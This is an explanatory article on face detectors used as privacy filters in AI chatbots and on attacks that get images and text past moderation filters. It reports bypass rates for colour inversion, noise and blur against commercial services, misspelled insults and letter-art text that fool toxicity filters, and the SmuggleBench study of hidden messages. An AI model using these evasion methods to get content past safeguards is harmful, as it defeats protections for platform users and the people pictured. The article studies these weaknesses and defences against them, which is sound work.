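A face detector locates any faces in a picture. Identifying whose they are is a separate task, called face recognition. A company that uses a detector to stop its chatbot naming people therefore has to treat politicians, children and strangers alike. Google did this with Bard in 2023. Several vendors have since adopted narrower rules, which depend more on the main model's refusals than on a filter.

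### From candidate boxes to a decision

A typical detector starts with thousands of boxes, called anchors, spread over the picture in many positions and sizes. For each anchor, a neural network produces a confidence score and a correction that fits the box more closely around the face.

One face usually sets off several overlapping boxes. To avoid counting it more than once, the detector compares boxes by their intersection over union, or IoU:

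IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes offset horizontally by 20 pixels share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. With an IoU cut-off of 0.5, the detector treats them as the same face and keeps only the box with the higher confidence. It also drops every box below the confidence threshold.

The product can then refuse any picture with a remaining box, blur the area inside each box, or accept the picture but restrict certain requests, such as edits to a real person's photograph. How well the detector protects people depends on this choice. Suppose a photograph shows three people and the detector misses each face independently with a probability of 10%. A rule that refuses the picture fails only when the detector misses all three faces, which happens 0.1% of the time. A rule that blurs faces leaves at least one visible 27%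 of the time (1 − 0.9³). In reality, faces in one photograph share the same light and focus, so misses tend to occur together, which makes the first figure too low and the second too high.

False alarms are a bigger problem for the refusal rule, because a single wrong box blocks the whole picture. If a detector scores 10,000 boxes in a picture without people, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, the product will refuse about 1% of such pictures.

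### What products do with faces

In July 2023, Google announced in *Bard’s latest update* that it was adding image uploads to Bard, along with the capabilities of Google Lens, its visual search tool. When Dong and colleagues tested Bard that September, it answered a photograph of a person with "Sorry, I can't help with images of people yet."

OpenAI began by blurring faces so that GPT-4 could not process them, The Decoder reported in 2023, citing the New York Times. According to Biometric Update, OpenAI did this partly because it was worried about places whose laws require consent for the use of biometric data. GPT-4 could already identify some public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page, but it did not match faces against pictures from across the internet the way the search tools Clearview AI and PimEyes do.

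Blurring kept blind people who used GPT-4 through Be My Eyes, an app that describes their surroundings, from getting descriptions of faces. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes called this frustrating and stressed that it was not asking for identification. Its users wanted to know what they and the people around them looked like. A week later, OpenAI said in its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) that it was designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. By then 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. A face detector can only mark a face for hiding, so the component that writes the description has to leave out the name.

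OpenAI therefore trained GPT-4V to refuse some questions about people. The model refused to identify anyone or to say whether two photographs showed the same person. It also refused most questions about sensitive traits such as age and race, and questions that can't be answered from a picture, such as what a woman's job is. OpenAI left open whether a model should identify public figures such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special treatment.

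Anthropic and Amazon both say their models refuse to name people in images. Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide whose code examples use Claude Opus 5.5, states this rule for Claude, as did an earlier version from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. AWS's *Image understanding limitations* states a similar rule for Amazon's Nova models and extends it to documents and videos. Neither company's rule mentions a face detector, so an attack like the one on Bard's face filter may have no target in these products.

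Not every vendor bars its models from naming people in photographs. Google has dropped Bard's blanket refusal, and its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Flash would name celebrities. The four models in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test would also name them, but GPT-5.4 would not.

Vendors now promote their image generators' ability to work with real faces. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised that its new ChatGPT image model kept "facial likeness consistent across edits". In 2026 Android Authority found signs in a test version of the ChatGPT app that OpenAI was preparing an option to store a reference photo and reuse it for new pictures. A filter that blocked every face would make these features useless. The vendor needs to know whether the person in the photo agreed to the edit, which no detector can determine from the pixels.

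Video generators raise the same problem. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, launched in 2025, described limits on uploading images that showed a photorealistic person. Google has a form for people to report AI-generated images and videos that use their likeness, but they must first find the content and upload a copy. The form can't be submitted if Google's automated system classifies the content as not made by Google's AI, so an error by that system would block a genuine complaint.

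### Missed faces, false faces and forbidden names

When a detector misses a face, the person in the picture loses the filter's intended protection. Researchers have documented such misses in Bard and, earlier, in Google's Cloud Vision API for developers. *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise* (2017) reports that adding noise could always make the API fail to find a face.

When a detector finds a face that isn't there, the user gets no answer about a harmless picture. The Bard study offers little evidence of how often this happened. Bard rejected one of the 100 unaltered pictures in the main test, but the paper doesn't report which filter was responsible or whether the picture contained a person.

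Main models can also mistake other things for faces. Bard described an altered picture of a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face, and GPT-4V mistook an altered picture of a snail for a face or figure. Because Bard answered instead of refusing, its face filter presumably found no human face in the panda picture, which suggests that the filter and the main model can disagree about the same image.

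A product can also name someone when it shouldn't, even if its detector works perfectly. OpenAI tested GPT-4V on public photographs of celebrities and members of Congress, and on photographs of employees, who stood in for less public people. It reported that it could steer the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone and reduce its accuracy to 0%. The accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so guessing would have scored about 20%, and the 0% therefore reflects refusal and not just poor recognition.

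OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they don't show how the model would respond to someone deliberately trying to get a name. A model that scores zero accuracy may still give wrong names, which can do more harm than right ones, for instance if someone uploads a picture of a suspected thief and the model names someone else.

### The singer on the poster

Dong and colleagues illustrate their attack on Bard's face filter with a picture of a woman. Bard refused the original but described the altered version as a promotional poster for "Lee Hyori's 2006 album, Stylish...E" and commented on the woman's hair. Lee Hyori is a South Korean singer, so at first sight getting past the face detector also seems to have enabled face recognition.

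The answer is at least partly wrong, because *Stylish...E* came out in 2003 and Lee's 2006 album was *Dark Angel*. The researchers counted any description as a success. They didn't discuss the name or confirm that the picture shows Lee or is a poster. Their face tests used collections of Flickr and press photographs, not album posters. If the example came from one of those collections, Bard's whole answer may be fabricated.

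If the picture does show Lee, Bard may have recognised her face, but it could also have read her name or the album's title on the poster, since a faint perturbation leaves large lettering legible. Or it may have recognised the whole image, because promotional pictures have many captioned copies online. Those copies could have been in Bard's training data, and Google had just connected Bard to its visual search tool. The wrong year doesn't show which of these happened, because a model can get a name in any of these ways and then add a false detail.

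The difference matters most for people who aren't famous. A product that recognises faces might name a stranger from a photograph just taken in the street, if it has learned that person's face, but one that only reads posters can't.

A controlled test would vary the face, the text and the familiarity of the image separately. The table lists the expected result if only one route is operating.

| Picture | Name from the face | Name from the text | Name from a known image |
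|---|---|---|---|
| Poster with the face covered | No | Yes | Probably |
| Poster with the text removed | Yes | No | Probably |
| Poster with both removed | No | No | Possibly |
| New, unpublished photograph of the singer, without text | Yes | No | No |

The new photograph is the most informative because no copy of it exists online. If the product repeatedly named Lee from it, and did not give her name to similar-looking women, the name would almost certainly have come from her face. One correct answer would not be enough, since it could be a guess at a famous name. The test would also need many people of varying fame.

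Google could have run this test with Bard's face filter switched off, but an outsider in 2023 could not, because Bard was meant to refuse every version with a visible face. OpenAI's identification tests don't separate the routes cleanly either, because GPT-4V may have been trained on the public celebrity photographs together with names. The employees' photographs are better for this purpose, provided they weren't already online.

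### Commercial detectors under ordinary noise

A face detector can miss a face even when nobody is attacking it, because photographs are often dark, blurred or badly compressed. In *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021) measured how these flaws affect the face-detection services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and whether they affect some people more than others.

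They took 66,662 photographs from four public collections and damaged each one in 75 ways, using 15 kinds of simulated damage at five levels of severity. The damage included random noise, blur, snow, fog and compression. With the originals, that made 5,066,312 images, which they sent to all three services between 19 and 29 May 2021 at a total cost of $17,507.55.

The collections had no boxes marking where the faces were. The researchers therefore used each service's own result on the undamaged photograph as the reference. With *n*(*x*) for the number of faces that a service finds in image *x*, and *x*′ for the damaged copy,

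error = 1 if *n*(*x*′) ≠ *n*(*x*), and 0 otherwise

To check this shortcut, they marked the faces in 772 photographs by hand. The error in the face count correlated strongly (0.91) with a standard measure that also accounts for the position of the boxes.

Even the best combination of service and collection had an average error of 7% on damaged images. Google's service did worse than Microsoft's on all four collections, and that was the only consistent ranking. The differences between groups of people were smaller than the effect of light:

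| Collection | Comparison | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | Feminine / masculine | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| MIAP | Feminine / masculine | 13.7% | 15.4% |
| Casual Conversations | Women / men | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| Casual Conversations | Lighter / darker skin | 8.5% | 9.7% |
| Casual Conversations | Bright / dim light | 7.8% | 12.5% |

The actors in Casual Conversations stated their own gender, while other people judged gender presentation in Adience and MIAP. On the fourth collection, UTKFace, the error rate was about 9% for both gender groups. Every service made more errors on older people in every collection. In Adience, the odds of an error were 31% higher for the oldest group than for the youngest.

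Gaps can be larger within subgroups than on average. Among men aged 19 to 45, errors were 35% more common for those with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. In dim light, however, the gap between skin types nearly disappeared because errors rose for everyone.

The benchmark measures a detector's stability rather than its accuracy. If a service misses a dark-skinned man's face in both the original photograph and the damaged copy, the error is zero because the count hasn't changed. The benchmark could therefore understate the disadvantage of a group whose faces the services often miss in clean photographs. The error is also the same for an extra face as for a lost one, although only the lost face weakens a privacy filter.

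Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, added three academic detectors: MogFace, TinaFace and YOLO5Face. They also replaced the count with average precision, a score based on whether the boxes found in the damaged copy match those in the original. They averaged it over IoU cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box that shifted by 20 pixels, which had an IoU of 0.67, would match at the first four cut-offs and fail at the other six.

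Across the 24 combinations of six detectors and four collections, results were worse for masculine-presenting people in 19, worse for feminine-presenting people in four and equal in one. Every detector did worse on darker skin, and all but YOLO5Face did worse in dim light. Results were always worse for the oldest group than for middle-aged people. The commercial services as a group were more robust than the academic detectors, but their gaps between demographic groups were no smaller overall.

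The second study seems to reanalyse the first study's responses from the commercial services with a better measure, so it isn't an independent replication for those services. It has the same number of images and the same bill to the cent, and its commercial tests predate MogFace, which came out in late 2021. The better measure makes it less likely that the gaps come from the face count, but the study doesn't show how the services performed at a later date. Its results for the three academic detectors are new evidence.

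The causes are uncertain. Dooley and colleagues point to brightness and pixel intensity as one possible reason for the errors on darker skin. They were surprised by the worse results for masculine-presenting people, because earlier work on face recognition had mostly found worse results for women. They suggest that hair may make a woman's head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

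Two later tests of chat products do not update the 2021 figures, and the services behind those figures may have changed since. In September 2023 Dong and colleagues reported Bard's results for each photo collection but did not break them down by age, gender or skin type. That same month OpenAI found that GPT-4V was about equally accurate across demographic groups at judging race, gender and age. But judging these traits is a different task from finding a face, and the main model did the judging rather than a face detector.

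### Unequal errors and unequal protection

If a product relies on a detector to hide faces, people whose faces it misses more often get less protection. As a rough estimate from the 2021 figures, a detector would miscount faces in 97 of 1,000 damaged photographs of people with darker skin and 85 of 1,000 of people with lighter skin. If every error were a missed face, 12 more people with darker skin than with lighter skin would go unprotected. Dim light would add 47 errors per 1,000 photographs compared with bright light, whoever was in the picture.

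This estimate assumes that the product uses a similar detector and receives photographs as badly damaged as those in the benchmark, though most uploads are probably cleaner. The figures also don't cover deliberate attacks, since Dooley and colleagues tested only simulated natural damage. A detector that misses older people more often in snow might not miss them more often when someone deliberately alters the picture.

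A second safeguard reduces failures but doesn't necessarily make them more equal across groups. Suppose the main model refuses 98% of requests to name someone, regardless of the person's group or whether the detector missed the face. With detector error rates of 8.5% and 9.7%, about 1.7 and 1.9 requests per 1,000 would get past both safeguards. The gap would shrink from 12 per 1,000 to about 0.2, but people with darker skin would still be 14% more likely to be exposed. If the model also refused less often for them, the relative gap would widen.

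Whether a missed face is a harm also depends on who uploaded the picture and why. A miss removes a protection from a stranger in someone else's photograph, but it lets a blind user get a description of her own father that the filter would have withheld. When a product blurs the faces it detects, groups whose faces it detects more reliably get more privacy but worse service.

A vendor could lower the threshold for everyone and accept more false alarms. Setting a different threshold for each group would mean first classifying people by age, gender or skin colour, and OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse most such requests. Brightening dark pictures before detection would avoid classifying people and would address the largest gap in the Casual Conversations results. It might not help much with the gap between skin types, which was larger in bright light than in dim light.

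## Ordinary image edits that change a filter's verdict

An attacker can also work without stand-in models. Blurring a picture, adding noise or changing its colours may change a filter's verdict, and free image software can do all three. Researchers call such edits model-agnostic because they require no knowledge of the filter.

Optimised perturbations, by contrast, are small and take a search to find. Morris (2017), in *How Google AI Was Tricked Into Thinking This Photo of Machine Guns*, describes how MIT students got Google's Cloud Vision API, an image-analysis service for developers, to label four machine guns as a helicopter after changes that people couldn't see. Ordinary edits are visible, and many exceed a budget like 16/255, though such a budget is a poor measure of how different a picture looks. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) points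 out that noise and blur can change pixel values a great deal without changing what the picture shows.

### Noise on Google's Cloud Vision API in 2017

On 7 April 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested the API through its public demonstration page for *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*. They mostly used impulse noise, also called salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces some colour values with the lowest or highest possible value. With *p* for the noise density, each value *v* becomes

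0 with probability *p*/2, 255 with probability *p*/2, and otherwise stays *v*

They started each picture at a density of 5% and added 5 percentage points at a time until the API failed. For ordinary photographs, failure meant that none of the new labels was related to the old ones. For pictures of faces or printed text, it meant that the API no longer found the face or the text.

Across 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, the API failed at an average noise density of 14.25%, and at 35% it failed on all of them. The API failed on 40 portraits at a higher density, 23.8% on average. The paper also shows a page of text that the API couldn't read at 35%, although a person still could. Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount, had similar effects.

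If the noise hits each colour value independently, a density of 14.25% corrupts at least one of the three values in about 37% of pixels. But density was tested in steps of 5 percentage points, so many pictures would have failed at a slightly lower density than the one recorded.

The researchers then cleaned the noisy pictures before submitting them, using a weighted average of neighbouring pixels for impulse noise and a smoothing filter for Gaussian noise. The API gave mostly the same answers as for the originals. In one example, noise had removed all the animal labels from a photograph of a gazelle and added "leaf" and "flower". After cleaning, all eight original labels returned, each within one percentage point of its original confidence.

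The study is often relevant to content moderation, but it didn't test it. Hosseini and his colleagues inferred that noise could get inappropriate pictures past a filter because the API failed on everything else they tried. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) likewise tested general labelling services, using pictures of cats on those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested dedicated detectors of illegal images.

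### Edits that spammers were already using

Better evidence about moderation came from images made to evade it. In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) searched about four million images from two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, and found 4,353 pornographic adverts that at least one of four filters had missed. Nearly half contained added noise, 35% had something covering part of the picture, 25% were at an angle, 19% had blur and only 4% had altered colours.

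The researchers also looked for optimised perturbations and found none. Their search tool could probably have found them, since it caught 196 of 200 that they made themselves. Spammers evidently didn't need such perturbations, because Google's filter caught only 1,310 of the adverts and 35.6% got past all four filters. But these figures don't measure how much pornographic spam the filters miss in general, because the researchers had left out every advert that all four caught.

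Random changes mostly cancel out in the very simple classifier described earlier. But the first layers of a real network respond to edges, and noise creates false edges everywhere. Many networks also set negative responses to zero, which removes the responses that would have cancelled the false edges. Yuan and colleagues compared what the first layer of Yahoo's open nudity detector extracted from clean and edited pictures, and found that the edits had badly degraded the edges.

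An edit can change a filter's score gradually. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) reports that the confidence of NudeNet, another open nudity detector, on generated images fell from 0.77 without noise to 0.68, 0.51 and finally 0.25 as Gaussian noise increased. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block images with the first three scores, but with a threshold of 0.6 it would block only the first two.

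### Seven edits on three moderation services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues published the largest test of this kind on commercial moderation services, with about 600,000 queries to omni-moderation, Rekognition and SafeSearch. They used two kinds of blur and two kinds of noise (Gaussian and salt-and-pepper), all with adjustable strength. They also used three fixed edits, which were converting to greyscale, inverting the colours, and swapping the red, green and blue channels.

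To compare the services, the researchers used the same 1,000 pornographic pictures for all three. Rekognition flagged 962 of them unedited, SafeSearch 985 and omni-moderation 912, and only these pictures counted. With *f*(*x*) for a service's verdict on picture *x*, and *T*(*x*) for the edited picture,

bypass rate = number of *x* with *f*(*x*) = unsafe and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = safe / number of *x* with *f*(*x*) = unsafe

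A picture that a service misses without any edit therefore can't count as a bypass, which was a possible problem with the Bard results. The fixed edits gave these rates, with the corresponding number of pictures in brackets:

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Channel swap | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |

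Amazon's result for inversion stands out, and it is more likely to come from inversion swapping light and dark areas than from the change in skin colour. Greyscale removes skin colour completely, yet only 17 pictures got past Rekognition that way. Yuan and colleagues did suspect that the Google and Yahoo filters they tested relied on skin colour.

An older experiment supports that explanation. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, trained a small network on greyscale traffic signs. It recognised 98.1% of ordinary test pictures but only 12.3% of their negatives, even though the pictures had no colour to lose. Ten people who did the same task scored 98.0% on the ordinary pictures and 96.4% on the negatives. The network did better on negatives of animals and vehicles, perhaps because birds and cars vary more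 in colour than stop signs. A filter's resistance to inversion may therefore depend largely on how varied its training pictures were, which Amazon doesn't disclose.

The bypass rate leaves out pictures that a filter misses without any edit. OpenAI's omni-moderation missed 88 of the 1,000 unedited pictures, more than the 74 that inversion got through. Someone with a large collection of pictures could get many past the filter by uploading them unedited.

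### How much of the picture has to survive

Adjustable edits need a limit, since enough noise will hide anything. Alecci and colleagues used a minimum similarity to the original, measured by the multi-scale structural similarity index, or MS-SSIM. It builds on an older index, SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch. For a patch *a* of the original and the same patch *b* of the edited picture,

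SSIM = (2μ*ₐ*μ*_b* + *c*₁)(2σ*ₐ_b* + *c*₂) / ((μ*ₐ*² + μ*_b*² + *c*₁)(σ*ₐ*² + σ*_b*² + *c*₂))

Here μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, and σ*ₐ_b* the covariance, which is high when the two patches are light and dark in the same places. The constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ only prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

If a patch has a variance of 1,600 and noise adds another 1,600 without changing the average brightness, the covariance stays at 1,600 and the score is about 3,200 / 4,800, or 0.67. MS-SSIM repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies and combines the results. Halving the picture's width and height averages each block of four pixels, which cuts the noise variance to 400. If the underlying pattern is coarse enough to survive the averaging, the score at that size is 3,200 / 3,600, or 0.89. A grainy photograph looks clearer from farther away for roughly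 the same reason.

For each picture and edit, the researchers took the strongest version that still met the similarity floor and checked whether it passed. With salt-and-pepper noise and a floor of 0.6, the results were:

| Service | Bypass rate | Pictures passed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 45.53% | 438 of 962 |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | 31.68% | 312 of 985 |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 30.37% | 277 of 912 |

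Google's and OpenAI's services had resisted inversion fairly well, but they let through almost a third of these noisy pictures. An attacker who tried several versions of each picture might get more through, because the researchers counted only one version and a weaker one sometimes passes when a stronger one doesn't.

The MS-SSIM floor of 0.6 is a sensible precaution, but that score doesn't correspond to a fixed level of visible detail, and the researchers don't report asking people what they could still see. MS-SSIM also averages over the whole picture. Blurring hardly changes a plain wall, so a photograph of a small wound against a wall can keep a high score after the wound has become a smudge. Inverted pictures score too low, because their covariance with the original is negative even though people recognise them easily. The floor applied only to the adjustable edits, but inverted pictures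 would have failed it.

According to an appendix to the study, Gaussian noise got all 912 pictures past omni-moderation at one or more of the tested strengths. Salt-and-pepper noise did so for 99.56%, Gaussian blur for 89.14% and box blur for 85.96%. The researchers use these figures to establish which pictures have a minimum successful strength. The 100% for Gaussian noise is misleading as a bypass rate, because this part of the study set no minimum similarity to the original picture. A filter ought to pass a picture that noise has turned into static, so if the tested strengths go that far, noise would get every picture past even a perfect filter.

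The 100% figure is also inflated because each picture had many chances to pass. If a picture had 20 versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Versions of the same picture aren't independent, so the real effect is smaller, but it still raises the figure.

For the same reason, it is hard to interpret the finding that the typical picture first passed at about 40% of the maximum noise. The researchers chose the maximum, and if they had doubled it, the typical picture would have first passed at about 20%.

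### When passing the picture does no harm

Some edits degrade a picture so much that passing it isn't a filter error. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust how models represent images, leaves out the strongest of five levels of damage because damage that severe often hides the object. A moderation study could set a similar limit, but the right limit isn't obvious and differs from picture to picture.

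Suppose a tester adds three levels of noise to 100 pictures that a filter blocked, then asks people who haven't seen the originals whether each one still shows forbidden content. The numbers are invented:

| Noise | Passed the filter | Still recognisable | Passed and still recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 15 | 100 | 15 |
| Medium | 60 | 80 | 45 |
| Heavy | 95 | 10 | 8 |

The bypass rate rises from 15% to 95%, but the least forbidden content reaches viewers under heavy noise. The last column is the one that matters to a platform, and attackers care about it too. Yuan and colleagues observe that if spammers hide everything in a pornographic advert, nobody will want the product.

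An edited picture can still do more harm than its recognisability at upload suggests, because a recipient may be able to undo the edit. Anyone who knows that a picture was inverted can restore the original by inverting it again. Noise is harder to remove, though the gazelle's labels show how much a simple filter can recover. An edit may also prevent one kind of harm but not another. Blur might protect a naked person's privacy by making them unidentifiable, while leaving the nudity obvious to a child who sees the picture.

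If the picture is going to a chatbot rather than a social network, the right test is whether the main model can still describe it, as in the Bard tests, rather than human judgment. Alecci and colleagues tested only the moderation services, so their results don't show whether the main model can.

### Why the rates differ between collections

The researchers ran a wider set of pictures through omni-moderation alone, because it is free. They added UnsafeBench, a collection sorted by type of harm, from which they took sexual content, violence and self-harm, and Hateful Memes, a collection of pictures with captions. The same three fixed edits had very different effects:

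| Edit | Pornographic pictures (912 flagged) | UnsafeBench (704 flagged) | Hateful Memes (1,337 flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Channel swap | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |
| Greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |

One plausible reason is how far the scores were from the threshold before the edit. Explicit pornography probably scores close to 1, so an edit has to lower the score a long way to change the verdict. UnsafeBench is more varied, and omni-moderation flagged only 23.4% of the 3,010 UnsafeBench pictures in the study, which suggests that many of the flagged ones were borderline. Since omni-moderation returns scores, a repeat of the study could check this by comparing pictures that had the same score before the edit.

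Omni-moderation doesn't check images for hate, so the 1,337 images it flagged in Hateful Memes must have triggered another category, such as violence or sexual content. Alecci and colleagues removed the categories it doesn't support from UnsafeBench but kept all the memes, and they describe the result as a weakness on content whose meaning comes from picture and text together. The result shows that edits can hide whatever triggered the flags, but it isn't evidence that omni-moderation detected a hateful message before the edit or missed one afterwards.

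Within UnsafeBench, pictures of self-harm were the easiest to get past the filter at every level of similarity, averaged over the edits. Sexual content came next, and violence was hardest at most levels. The paper gives only a combined total of flagged pictures for the three categories, so the self-harm result may rest on a small number. The cause is unknown. Signs of self-harm can be small, such as thin cuts on an arm, and noise or blur would remove those before it removed a naked body. The same pattern would appear if the self-harm pictures had scored only just high enough to be flagged before they were edited.

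The kind of image damage that face detectors handle worst also varies with the photographs. In the benchmark by Dooley and colleagues, noise was the hardest for five of six detectors on one collection, while zoom blur was the hardest for all six on another. A vendor that tests its filter with one edit on one set of pictures therefore learns little about how it handles other edits or other pictures.

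### Cleaning, repeated checks and human review

Noise removal is the easiest defence to apply. It appeared very effective in the 2017 tests, where the researchers knew which noise they had added and chose a filter to match. Goodman and Wei found that a median filter worked better on salt-and-pepper noise and a Gaussian filter on Gaussian noise. A service that receives pictures from strangers has to guess the type of noise, and smoothing a clean picture can erase details that the moderation model needs.

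Goodman and Wei couldn't install defences in the commercial services, so they trained their own classifier on four kinds of animal. They combined noise filters with training on edited pictures and measured how often the classifier was right:

| Edit | Correct without defence | Correct with defence |
|---|---|---|
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 60% | 80% |
| Rotation | 70% | 80% |
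| Single colour or greyscale | 40% | 80% |
| Blending with another picture | 25% | 40% |

Noise filters did not improve accuracy on rotated pictures, so all the improvement there came from training. Blending was the hardest edit to defend against. With four animals to choose from, 25% accuracy is no better than guessing, and the defence recovered only part of the accuracy lost to blending. Training on edited pictures lowered accuracy on clean ones from 99.5% to 98.5%. This drop is small, but the task was easy, and the drop could be larger for a filter with dozens of categories.

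Training a network on some edits doesn't necessarily make it more accurate on others. When Hosseini and colleagues trained a network on shifted and mirrored handwritten digits, its accuracy on negative images fell from 34.7% to 12.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary digits barely changed.

A service can also check several versions of each upload and block it if any version looks unsafe. Inverting the colours of a colour-inverted picture gives back the original, which the filter already flags. Apart from small losses from compression, one extra check would therefore stop all 423 of the pictures that got past Rekognition. Channel swaps have five possible rearrangements, so reversing an unknown one could take five extra checks. Noise can't be reversed exactly, so the defence works only if at least one cleaned copy reveals enough for the filter to flag it.

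Blocking a picture if any version of it is flagged means that each extra version adds a chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures and its mistakes on four versions are independent, it will block 3.9% of them under this rule. In practice the mistakes will overlap, so the increase will be smaller. AWS charges by the number of images, so checking four versions costs about four times as much. OpenAI's service is free, so extra checks only take more time.

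Yuan and colleagues' search tool repeated its check differently, finding each person in a picture and examining that region separately, so that noise or stickers elsewhere had less effect. In a test on 250 spam pictures and 250 harmless ones, it caught 212 of the spam pictures and wrongly flagged 21 of the harmless ones. Finding text and checking the regions took 221 minutes for 10,000 pictures on one computer with an ordinary graphics card. At that speed, a platform with a million uploads a day would need 16 such computers, which a large company could easily afford. False alarms would be a bigger problem, because the tool would wrongly flag about 84,000 uploads a day if ordinary uploads resembled the harmless test pictures.

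OpenAI suggests using its moderation results to send some content to human reviewers. A person can usually recognise an inverted or noisy picture at once. But reviewers see only the pictures sent to them, and a successful edit makes a picture look harmless to the filter that decides which ones to send. A platform could also send them pictures that score just below the threshold. If 2% of a million daily uploads fell in that range and each took ten seconds, review would take about 56 hours a day, or seven full-time shifts. With a threshold of 0.6, this would catch a picture that NudeNet scored at 0.51, but probably not one it scored at 0.25.

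It might be more efficient to also look for signs of editing, such as heavy noise or reversed brightness, and send those pictures to reviewers whatever their score. Night photographs are noisy too, so this would add some harmless pictures to the queue. Alecci and colleagues also point out that human moderation is slow and inconsistent and exposes reviewers to harmful material. They recommend it for uncertain or high-risk cases, alongside repeated checks and regular testing with realistic edits. They didn't test any of these defences on the three services, so we don't know how far the bypass rates would fall.

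None of the three vendors appears to have responded publicly to the study. AWS says version 7 of its moderation model improved overall accuracy, but that version dates from 2024, and a filter can become more accurate on unedited pictures without getting better at recognising colour-inverted ones.

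## Harmful messages that people can read and filters miss

Noise and blur get a forbidden picture past a filter but also degrade it. Someone who wants to spread a message, such as a slur, a threat or the address of an illegal shop, can often avoid this problem by writing it in a form that creates a perception gap, where people read the message easily but the filter either doesn't register it or doesn't connect its parts.

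A perception gap also differs from a jailbreak, in which someone gets a model to break its rules. A jailbreak works only if the model takes in an instruction and acts on it, while a hidden message is meant for other people and works best if the model never detects it. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much against hidden messages, because the model doesn't detect the harmful content.

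### Altered insults and letters made of characters

Text filters had this problem before image filters attracted much attention. In 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective, a free service that scores how toxic a comment is. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017), Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues took nine comments from Perspective's demonstration website and changed the spelling, punctuation or spacing of the insults. On 24 February 2017 the originals scored 79% to 91%, and the altered versions 2% to 20%. They chose alterations that worked and found Perspective fairly robust to random misspellings, so these scores don't show how often an ordinary typo would have hidden an insult.

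Perspective also rated harmless comments as toxic. A comment telling people who disagreed about climate change that they were *not* idiots scored 73%, compared with 84% without the "not". Perspective detected the insult but did not properly account for the negation. *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026) reports the same fault in later tests, though those date from 2023 or earlier.

In *Read Over the Lines*, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2024) drew toxic phrases in large letters made of smaller characters, using 269 fonts that people could read easily. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and the open filter Detoxify did not detect the toxicity. Ten language models also failed, often misreading the text as "hello". Some, including GPT-4o, could still detect this kind of lettering, so a filter could block all text that uses it, but this would also block harmless banners.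 Training Llama 3.1 70B on examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 18%, but only to 96% when harmless sentences filled the large letters.

Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026 and will not help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) review 241 papers that used or studied the service. They conclude that it misses implicit hate, which takes background knowledge to recognise, and too often flags reclaimed slurs and African-American English. The scores from 2017 are a poor guide to Perspective in 2026 because Jigsaw has retrained it, without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%.

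Hartmann and colleagues also consider the alternatives inadequate. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity, while with guard models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the policy defines toxicity. They also criticise OpenAI for offering its moderation model only under a "latest" label, but OpenAI's reference page lists a dated version. Their position paper reports no new tests of altered text. They acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

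### SmuggleBench

*Making MLLMs Blind* (Li, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) introduced SmuggleBench, a collection of 1,700 images containing harmful messages that people can read. The researchers call hiding such messages from filters "adversarial smuggling". Several of them work at Hello Group, the company behind Xuanwu.

Researchers gathered roughly a million candidate images from the open web to find out which techniques people were already using. Software grouped similar images into hundreds of clusters, then experts merged clusters and dropped irrelevant ones until nine techniques remained.

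Six of the techniques, which account for 1,400 images, make the text hard for a model to read. The text may be tiny, partly covered, low in contrast, handwritten or distorted, or it may be an AI-generated scene whose shapes form letters when viewed as a whole. The other 300 images keep the text legible but disguise its meaning by burying it in a long harmless text, presenting it as an everyday object such as a receipt, or splitting it across several parts of the picture. The researchers collected 1,100 of the images from the web and generated the rest. Three people checked each image, and it stayed in the collection only if at least two agreed on what it said.

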